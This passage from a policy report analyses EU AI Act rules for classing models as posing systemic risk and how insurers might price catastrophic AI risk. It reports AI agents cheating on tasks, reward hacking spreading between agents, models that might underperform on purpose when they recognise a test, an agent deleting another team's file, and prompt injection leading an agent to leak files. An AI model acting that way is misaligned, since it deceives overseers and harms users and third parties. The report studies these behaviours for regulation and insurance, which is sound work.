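The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public, nor does any rebuttal request, rebuttal decision or designation. Some rebuttals may have happened in private, since the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page tells providers to file their notices through a confidential platform. The alert procedure is very new. The panel of 60 experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

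### What classification costs a provider

The provider of a model classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that risk assessment continues throughout the model's life, starting with the main training run. An open-source developer also loses its exemption from some documentation duties.

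Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its powers include demanding documents, getting access to models to evaluate them and ordering corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with €100 million. The Commission can fine providers of ordinary general-purpose models too, but providers in the systemic-risk class have more duties that they can be fined for breaching. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

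The first cases may come from the break-ins of 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, although the Act exempts research and some lawyers doubt that it covers these incidents. The reported dispute is about how the companies handled risk, not whether their models belong in the systemic-risk class.

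### What evidence counts in a rebuttal

The European Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the provider should support with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once.

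The Commission then considers whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would therefore have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one whose model used 5 × 10^25, if both models had the same benchmark scores.

A provider can't keep its model out of the systemic-risk class by promising filters or vetted access, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk that these measures are meant to reduce. Once the model is in the class, the provider can use them to meet its duty to reduce that risk. This approach excludes a factor that may greatly affect the actual harm. In Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime estimate, the way a developer released its model changed the harm more than 200-fold. But those figures were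 guesses, and a provider can weaken a filter after it wins an exemption, so the Commission has good reason to look at the model alone.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a provider may have to submit its arguments months before it has a model to test. Suppose it plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the total before the run starts. Once it knows the run will exceed the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it has to include its arguments with the notice. Its benchmark results would then be forecasts from smaller models, and compute doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. If the Commission accepts a forecast that turns out too low, the provider has to notify it again. Article 52 doesn't mention a second attempt with the real results if the Commission rejects the forecast.

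Filing arguments also does not suspend the provider's duties, so the provider has to keep evaluating its model while it waits for a decision. It can see a draft of any rejection and respond to it, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. A rebuttal therefore saves the provider little work in the early months, which may be one reason why none has become public.

A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model under the guidelines, however much compute went into it, so its provider has no presumption to rebut. The provider most likely to need a rebuttal is one whose general-purpose model turned out weak for its size.

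### A standard that moves with the leaders

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The European Commission accepts this and writes that it has no fixed level of capability in mind.

A provider could therefore win a rebuttal by showing that its rivals' models are more dangerous. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones". By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much harder one. A new model with the same abilities that Mythos Preview had in April might no longer count as one of the most advanced, even though it would be just as capable of attacking the first network.

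The definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so it doesn't solve the problem. Even severe harm may fall outside the definition if it comes from an ability that most competent models share.

The relative standard is defensible because regulators and defenders understand the newest abilities least, and a regulator with limited staff can't follow every model closely. But a provider can then rebut the presumption by showing that its model is behind the leading ones, without showing that it is safe.

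It is also unclear how a model leaves the class when others overtake it. The Commission compares a model with the leaders at the time of notification, and Article 52 has no procedure for removing a model that has since fallen behind. The Commission could raise the threshold, as it suggests in an older set of answers about the Act, or introduce additional thresholds.

### A formula for "most advanced"

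Applying the standard requires ranking models by general capability. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a way to do this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote the paper as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

They compared 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions across many subjects. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test, and HumanEval consists of programming tasks.

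Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. A statistical method called principal component analysis uses this to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In this data the best single sum captured 69% of the variation, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. If P, G, M and H are a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a number from 0 to 1, the sum is

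score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The regulator then picks a model that it considers to be right on the border and uses that model's score as the line. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gives a line of 0.99. An invented Model A with results of 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.88 would be above it:

2.60 × 0.70 + 3.27 × 0.50 + 2.30 × 0.60 + 1.98 × 0.88 − 5.25 ≈ 1.33

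The table compares it with other cases. The scores for real models come from the study, which used unrounded weights.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect results | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.90 | Above |
| Model A (invented) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.33 | Above |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 | Sets the line |
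| Model B (invented) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.67 | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 | Below |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the EU's threshold, yet the model falls clearly below the GPT-4o line. If the Commission had adopted this formula and this line, Meta would have had a reasonable argument that the presumption was wrong about its model.

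The choice of border model matters at least as much as the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic border model than GPT-4o. Neither is in their data, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 2.79. Moving the line from GPT-4o to o1-preview reduces the number of models on or above it from 9 of 33 to 2. No statistical method can determine which border model the Commission should choose, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority.

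The ranking is fairly stable. In checks they describe as preliminary, Hobbhahn and colleagues found that more than 95% of the pairs of models stayed in the same order when they dropped any one of the four benchmarks or added random errors of about 5 percentage points to the results. But a stable ranking based on exam-style tests may still order models wrongly by their ability to do harm. Under a recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of both capabilities and systemic risk. The formula addresses only capabilities, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether it is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

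### When the benchmarks are too easy

No model can score above 4.90, and the formula's four tests are now too easy to separate the leading models. A model that gets 97% on every test scores 4.60, and one that gets 99% scores 4.80. The second could be far better at long, difficult tasks, or the gap could come from a few mislabeled questions. The formula would still identify a weak model, since one that gets 60% on every test scores only 0.84. It doesn't help a provider whose model does very well on these old tests but is well behind the leaders on harder work.

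Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this. They propose dropping a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum, and in May 2025 they suspected that HumanEval no longer distinguished frontier models. They also suggest adding small versions of two tests in which models work as agents, one on software repairs and one on machine learning.

They recommend revising the benchmarks, the line and the test instructions every six months. They would also avoid tests that cost more than about $1,000 or take a skilled person more than three days to set up and run. These limits keep the burden on small providers low, but tests hard enough to distinguish between the current leading models can exceed them. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range would total about $2,000 at the median cost of a successful run.

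A six-month cycle would also be fast for EU lawmaking, because the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to change the threshold or add benchmarks. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the Commission's list of priorities for the year. The threshold in the July 2026 text is still 10^25.

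### Providers that want a low score

A provider that hopes to stay out of the systemic-risk class wants low benchmark scores, although developers normally want high ones. It doesn't need to lower its scores by much. If Model A lost 5 percentage points on each test, its overall score would fall from 1.33 to 0.82, which is below the cutoff.

This can easily happen by accident. DeepSeek-R1 scored worse than Llama 2 7B, a much older and smaller model, because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed and reported the fault, but a provider seeking an exemption would have no reason to look for such faults.

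The study proposes several guards:

- The regulator specifies how to run each test, including the prompting method and the number of runs.
- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- If the regulator gets a much better result with the method the provider said it used, the regulator's result counts.
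- The regulator can keep some questions secret.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to help, since customers avoid models with poor scores. That is plausible for a commercial model, because the Commission can compare the provider's filing with its advertising. Reputation helps less with a model that the provider hasn't trained yet, or with agent tests, whose results depend heavily on the tools and instructions. These safeguards are also aimed at developers, so a model that underperformed of its own accord when it recognized a test could still get a low score even if the developer followed the specified procedure exactly.

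Another part of the proposal would make deliberate underperformance easier. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would excuse a model from further tests if it scored below an illustrative 65% on MMLU-Pro. A provider would then have to depress only one result instead of four. The Commission could avoid this by allowing the shortcut only for models below the compute threshold, whose providers have no presumption to rebut.

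### Evidence for designating a smaller model

The Commission can use evidence unrelated to rankings when it considers a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with measures of size, such as parameters, training data and compute. Other criteria cover test results, access to tools and the number of users.

The number of users is the easiest of these criteria to check, because the Commission doesn't have to test the model. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is one criterion among several and doesn't settle the designation.

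In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain why a widely used model could matter even if it is far from the frontier. If a chatbot argued against AI regulation whenever anyone asked about it, the effect on each user would be slight, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are. They propose that large providers report monthly user numbers.

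If the Commission designated a model because of its reach, the provider might object that the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and that its model has none. The Commission could answer that Article 51 also covers models with an equivalent impact. As far as the public record shows, no court has decided between these readings.

Safety benchmarks measure harmful behavior more directly. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), Vanschoren proposes using them alongside a capability test, but finds they are still in development. They would probably be more useful to the Commission than to a provider. The Commission could use a bad result to support a designation, but a good result may only show that the model's safeguards work, which the Commission doesn't accept as a ground for rebuttal.

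A third kind of evidence is how a model's behavior changes after somebody modifies it. The guidelines treat everything the original provider does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, but they use compute to judge modifications by other companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the limit is 3 × 10^24. But later training can add abilities or remove safeguards with far less compute than that. The studies that the European Commission (2025) published include a framework for treating a modified model as new when its behavior has changed. This would catch important modifications that use little compute, provided that somebody ran the same tests before and after the modification and could tell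 a real change from noise.

### Whether rebuttal and override are usable now

A provider can realistically rebut the presumption today if its model is far behind the leading ones, because even old benchmarks can show a large gap and an error of a few points wouldn't change the result. A provider near the frontier has little to work with. The Commission hasn't said which model marks the border or which tests it will use, the evidence may be a forecast, and any doubt counts against the provider. Most general models above 10^25 FLOP will therefore stay in the systemic-risk class whatever they can do. This costs the providers of harmless models money, but the error is tolerable as long as the class brings a duty to test and report rather than a ban.

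Current tests are better suited to designating a model than to rebutting the presumption, because a single success can be enough to show an ability. If a model trained with 10^24 operations took over a hardened network, the Commission could argue, without a precise ranking, that the model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. That argument would become harder to make as the most advanced models improved, even if this model remained dangerous, and the Commission might then have to rely on the model's impact instead.

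Somebody also has to run that test. Providers below the threshold don't have to look for systemic risks, and the Commission can't examine every small model. It could ask the scientific panel to focus on models that score unusually well for their compute, starting with those that already have many users. Public benchmarks are good enough for this first selection, and the Commission could then use its power to access models for more expensive tests.

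## Pricing catastrophic AI risk without a loss history

The European Commission needs only a yes or no answer to classify a model, whereas an insurer has to express the risk as an amount of money. Insurers can calculate that amount for car crashes and house fires from past claims. There have been no claims for an AI catastrophe, so an insurer that wants to cover one has to base its calculation on something else.

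### How an insurer builds a premium

The expected loss is only the first part of a premium. The insurer also has to hold capital for bad years, and its investors want a return on that capital. If the insurer doubts its own estimates, it adds a margin for uncertainty. The premium then has to pay for administration, sales and profit. Roughly,

premium = (expected loss + cost of capital + margin for uncertainty) / (1 − share for expenses and profit)

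Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each paying $1 million if the customer's AI system causes a serious accident. Each customer has a 1% chance of an accident in a year, so the expected loss is $10 million. If the accidents are independent, even the worst year in 200 brings only about 19 claims. The insurer needs about $9 million of capital beyond the expected loss, which costs $0.72 million at 8% a year. If expenses and profit take 30% of the premium and there is no margin for uncertainty, the insurer has to collect

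(10 + 0.72) / 0.7 ≈ $15.3 million, or $15,300 a policy.

Now suppose 500 of the customers use the same model. Each year, a flaw in that model has a 1% chance of causing an accident at all 500, and every customer also has a 0.5% chance of an unrelated accident. The expected loss is still about $10 million, but the worst year in 200 now costs about $500 million. Because of this accumulation risk, the extra capital costs $39 million a year, and the premium rises to about $70,300 a policy, more than four times what it was.

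### Which conditions AI strains

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says a risk is usually insurable when many policyholders face it independently, losses are accidental and have a definite time, place, cause and cost, insurers can calculate the chance of a loss, and customers can afford the premium. Trout has a commercial interest because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He is also lead author of the July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose other contributors include people from insurers, AI developers and universities.

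In that report, Trout and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply more than 80% of the enterprise market for foundation models, which makes losses less independent. The cause of a loss can also be unclear, because a failure may come from the model or from the software a customer built around it. The chance of a loss keeps changing. They cite evidence that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold between annual renewals.

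The start-up's own analysis, which Trout and colleagues present with many caveats, found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. But insurers pay for each incident, so an insurer whose premiums didn't grow with usage would still have lost money. Individual incidents also became more expensive. A typical incident in 2022 was an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over AI search results that it blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts.

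Trout and colleagues think private insurers can learn to handle these ordinary claims. They expect limited private cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

### Test results as a pricing input

Trout and colleagues propose calculating expected loss as severity × probability × exposure, where exposure is how much the customer uses AI. The insurer would then multiply the result by factors for the system's design, the customer's sector and accumulation risk, and divide by one minus the profit margin.

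Imagine a customer-service agent that handles a million conversations a year, of which 1 in 100,000 leads to a $20,000 claim. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × $20,000 = $200,000.

With a factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky sector and 1.2 for accumulation, and a 10% profit margin, the premium is $320,000.

Some of these inputs are available now. The model's developer can count the conversations. The insurer can estimate severity from similar human mistakes, since a chatbot that leaks a customer's data does about as much damage as an employee who does the same. Red teaming can show how bad a failure could get, for example whether an attacker can make the agent send money.

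Probability is harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations, which run the customer's own system under realistic conditions and count its failures. These have one advantage over claims data, because they describe the customer's current system rather than the average system of a year or more ago.

But the 3/n bound applies here too. After 3,000 clean runs, the expected loss could still be as high as $20 million, 100 times the figure above. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. That many runs might be feasible for short conversations, but not for long agent tasks. To price a catastrophe, the insurer would also need a test that reproduces the circumstances of an event that has never happened.

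### Gallagher Re's objection

In June 2026 Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), concluded that current evaluation methods are unfit for underwriting. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarizes its reasons. Benchmarks measure performance, but a high-scoring model can still misread instructions or invent facts in ways that create legal liability. Developers increasingly train on benchmark material, and top scores cluster so closely that they no longer separate good risks from bad ones. No current method measures whether many customers' systems would fail together, which matters most for how much capital an insurer must hold.

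Trout and colleagues largely agree with Gallagher Re about benchmarks, which they consider useful for triage but poor for pricing a particular deployment. Their proposal relies on performance evaluations instead. Gallagher Re's criticism still partly applies to these, because a deployed system can receive a practically infinite range of inputs and a test covers only a few of them. The cost of testing is a bigger obstacle for small policies than for large ones. Running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, which is less than 2% of a $320,000 premium but about a third of a $15,300 one.

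Gallagher Re is also concerned about access to models. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners because of its hacking ability, so most insurers and independent testers could not examine it. This affects even insurers whose customers will never use the model, because a cyber insurer has to pay when an attacker uses somebody else's model against its customer. If restricted access becomes normal, Gallagher Re expects insurers to price uncertainty instead of risk, which usually means higher premiums or narrower cover. Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, writes that benchmarking methods will need to "evolve significantly".

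But GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, performed about as well as the restricted Mythos Preview in AISI's cyber tests. An insurer could therefore learn something about Mythos Preview from a public model, although it couldn't use either result to estimate how many successful attacks to expect.

### Would a cheating score justify a different premium?

The security start-up Gray Swan now publishes scores that look ready for an insurer to use. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, the best of 20 models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

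The score doesn't measure severity, so an insurer can't assume that losses rise in proportion to cheating and charge almost 80 times as much for the second model. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The same carelessness might cost nothing at a firm with backups and millions at a bank. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of user complaints about agents from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives some idea of how much severity varies. An AI classifier rated 41% of its 3,607 unverified reports as negligible and 3.4% as severe. A model that rarely cheats could therefore be more expensive to insure than one that often cheats harmlessly, if it occasionally wipes a database.

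The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of cyber test runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because they come from older models on a different kind of task. But an insurer shouldn't treat a low score as a lasting trait of a company's models.

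A score for one agent also may not apply to a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Failures that spread this way occur in clusters, so testing agents in isolation could understate both the expected loss and the capital the insurer needs.

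Actuaries deal with weak evidence by giving it only partial weight, a method known as credibility weighting. Suppose the average model cheats in 20% of runs and the insurer gives the score a weight of 10%. The price factors for the two models are

0.9 + 0.1 × (0.8/20) ≈ 0.90 and 0.9 + 0.1 × (62.8/20) ≈ 1.21.

The better model gets a discount of about 10% and the worse one a surcharge of about 21%. Current evidence can justify differences of this size, but not an 80-fold difference. The insurer could then record scores alongside claims and give the scores more weight if they predict losses. It should ignore small gaps between models because the scores are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be almost double its score.

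Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which answers one of Gallagher Re's complaints. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, but pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### Pricing by system features

An insurer can also base prices on features it can inspect. Trout and colleagues would ask whether an agent only recommends actions or carries them out, whether customers use it directly, and how closely people supervise it. They mention safeguards such as the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted material, access private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. An agent that can do all three could read a malicious web page and then send a customer's files to the attacker.

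Insurers in other fields have used this method. American property insurers use a score for each community's fire protection, based on factors such as water supply and firefighters' training. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering inspections. Those insurers could use engineering knowledge or records of fires to judge which features mattered, but AI insurers mostly have to guess how much each feature matters.

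Trout and colleagues support their claim that good selection is profitable by showing that the best quarter of cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of premiums in claims than the market as a whole. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they ranked the insurers by that same share, and some insurers would do much better than others in any year through luck alone. A better test would first identify the insurers with the strictest requirements, then check whether they went on to have fewer claims.

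### Expert scenarios and catastrophe models

For events that neither tests nor inspections can reveal, insurers turn to expert judgment. Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (June 2026) quoted the chief executive of the insurer Everest on the possibility that AI could let hackers bring down Microsoft's Azure cloud service. He placed this "way, way, way out of the tail", meaning that it was too unlikely to be worth much worry. He may be right, but an underwriter can't tell whether he means once in a thousand years or once in a million. Such judgments also go out of date quickly. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network, though that is still far from disabling a cloud service.

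More formal scenarios produce numbers, but insurers have to check what those numbers measure. Trout collected estimates of catastrophic cyber losses in the United States. One from 2023 put insured losses from a once-in-250-years event at $30 billion, while another from the same year put economic losses over five years at $1.1 trillion. Much of the gap exists because the first estimate counts only insured losses and the second counts all economic damage. An insurer needs an estimate of insured losses and a probability, but hand-picked scenarios often don't include a probability.

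A catastrophe model combines many scenarios. Modelers list possible events and give each a yearly probability. They then estimate each policyholder's loss from each event and apply the policy terms to find the insurer's loss. By simulating thousands of years, they can estimate how often the insurer's total loss will exceed any given amount. Hurricane modelers can check their work against long storm records, but AI modelers have no comparable record, so the event probabilities would again come from experts.

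The list of policyholders is much easier to get right than the probability of a loss. In the invented portfolio, an insurer that knows 500 of its customers share a model knows it could lose $500 million at once, even if it doesn't know whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.1%. It can use that figure to decide how much cover it can safely sell, but not what to charge.

### Limits, exclusions and what insurers sell now

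A policy limit protects the insurer when it can't estimate the probability of a claim. If the chance of a full claim on a policy with a $50 million limit is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the expected loss is between $50,000 and $1 million. The insurer may charge far too little, but it can't lose more than $50 million on the policy, and the customer bears any loss above that.

According to Trout and colleagues, specialist insurers were selling AI cover in mid-2026 with limits of up to $50 million, for losses such as data leaks, invented facts and copyright infringement. The policies were expensive and often narrow, and the largest companies would want limits 10 to 100 times higher. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and standards, but several of their report's contributors work for companies that would profit from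 that market.

Most AI risk falls under ordinary business policies that don't mention it, an arrangement insurers call silent coverage. Insurers have started to remove this coverage. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies by using a standard form from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. Large insurers such as W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own exclusions. Insurers that exclude AI risk also lose the chance to learn from the claims.

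Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion, for losses caused by a failure in the underlying foundation model. In the invented portfolio, it would remove losses from the shared flaw, and with them most of the capital cost. But after a loss, the insurer and customer would have to agree on whether the model or the customer's software caused it. An investigator might have to rerun the same prompts on the model without the customer's software, which is possible only if someone kept the logs.

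Policies must also define what counts as a single event. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. AI could produce harder versions of that dispute. Suppose a flaw makes an agent give 100 customers bad advice that costs each of them $1 million, under a policy that pays at most $10 million per event. The insurer owes $10 million if the flaw is the event and $100 million if each conversation is a separate event.

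### Insurers' record with earlier catastrophes

Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well with very little data. In 1981 a study, which Trout cites, worked backward from the premiums for nuclear power plants. It inferred that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The official estimate, from 1975, was once in 20,000. If every such accident used up a $500 million policy, the two estimates would give very different expected losses:

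- Insurers: $500 million / 400 = $1.25 million a year
- Official estimate: $500 million / 20,000 = $25,000 a year

The gap is fiftyfold. A 1992 review of accident data found that the insurers' figure had been closer to the truth.

This is impressive, but it has limits as a model for AI. Premiums include a charge for capital and uncertainty, so insurers may have believed the accident rate was lower than the study inferred. Even if their estimate was five times lower, at one accident in 2,000 reactor-years, it would still be ten times the official rate. The study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and if the premiums already reflected that accident, they would deserve less credit as a forecast.

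Nuclear insurers also had advantages that AI insurers lack. They worked through a single pool, inspected every plant and covered machines that changed slowly. They still didn't cover a full catastrophe. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957.

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event had cost insurers. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

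COVID-19 gives a cleaner comparison, because different insurers faced the same pandemic. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and fared fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled otherwise.

| Peril | Treatment beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage | Priced plant by plant, with inspections | Profitable; frequency estimate better than the official one |
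| Major cyberattacks | Priced, with limits and exclusions | Claims took 32.4% of premiums in 2017 despite two global attacks; much more in 2020 and 2021 |
| Pandemic deaths | Included in life insurers' models | Losses manageable |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Not foreseen by business insurers | Heavy losses |
| Terrorism before September 2001 | Covered at no extra charge | $32.5 billion in claims, then widespread withdrawal |

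Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently once they recognize it and fail when they haven't thought of it. The record broadly supports him, but hindsight makes the distinction look sharper than it was. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had not anticipated how large an attack could be. Trout also attributes cyber insurers' bad results in 2020 and 2021 to the unforeseen pandemic, although they already covered ransomware.

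By this reasoning, insurers could learn to price AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems, because both are recognized dangers. But cyber insurers suffered losses because a pandemic moved office workers home, and AI could cause losses just as indirectly.

### What a price of 6% to 10% implies

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few of them would sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. The AI prices are his expectations, not quotes, but we can use them to do roughly what the 1981 study did for reactors.

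Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. If a policy with a $300 million limit has an annual premium of 6% of the limit, and the insurer expects to pay out 40% of that premium, its expected loss is $7.2 million a year, or 2.4% of the limit. With a 10% premium and a 60% payout, the expected loss is $18 million a year, or 6% of the limit. If every claim used up the whole limit, insurers would expect such a catastrophe at each developer about once every 42 years in the first case and once every 17 years in the second.

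The calculation probably makes the odds look more alarming than insurers believe they are, because much more of the premium goes toward the cost of capital when many losses can happen at once. In the invented portfolio with the shared flaw, the expected loss was only about 14% of the premium.

| Price, share of limit | Expected claims, share of premium | Expected yearly loss on $300 million | Full-limit loss once in |
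|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 40% | $7.2 million | 42 years |
| 10% | 60% | $18 million | 17 years |
| 6% | 14% | $2.5 million | 119 years |
| 10% | 14% | $4.2 million | 71 years |

The same range of prices is therefore compatible with one catastrophe in 17 years or one in 119, and a margin for uncertainty would lower the implied odds further. A legislator who wanted to use insurance prices as evidence of AI risk would have to ask insurers to report the expected loss separately.

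### The case for a compulsory mutual

Trout doubts that the ordinary insurance market would provide much more than $500 million of cover per developer. He also thinks a weak legal requirement, such as one for only about $100 million of general AI cover, would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries that exist only to cover their parent.

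He would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insuring themselves through a subsidiary would not count, and the insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such a policy, so he expects the developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies create a joint pool.

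A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would address part of the measurement problem, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers and could advise it. With billions of dollars at risk and only a few members, it would have reason to study each one closely. The members would also share the benefits of safety research that no single company wants to pay for. The nuclear industry formed such a mutual, which works alongside an institute that inspects plants.

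The mutual would still be fragile in its early years. Suppose five developers each have $2 billion of cover and a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so premiums at that level would take 20 years to cover one claim. If the catastrophe came in the third year, the members would have to make up the difference. The members' promise to pay after an accident makes the initial price less important, but it works only if the other members can still afford to pay.

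The main objection to this plan comes from Schwarcz and Wolff's history of cyber insurance, in which prices did little to reward good security. They expect insurers to have similar trouble pricing the risk of each AI developer.

Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be difficult, but argues that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic safeguard, as cyber insurers did when they began to demand more than a password for logins. He also argues that even a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations would discourage the company from expanding too fast. Cyber insurance has been profitable in most years, which he takes as a sign that insurers judged the overall level of risk about right.

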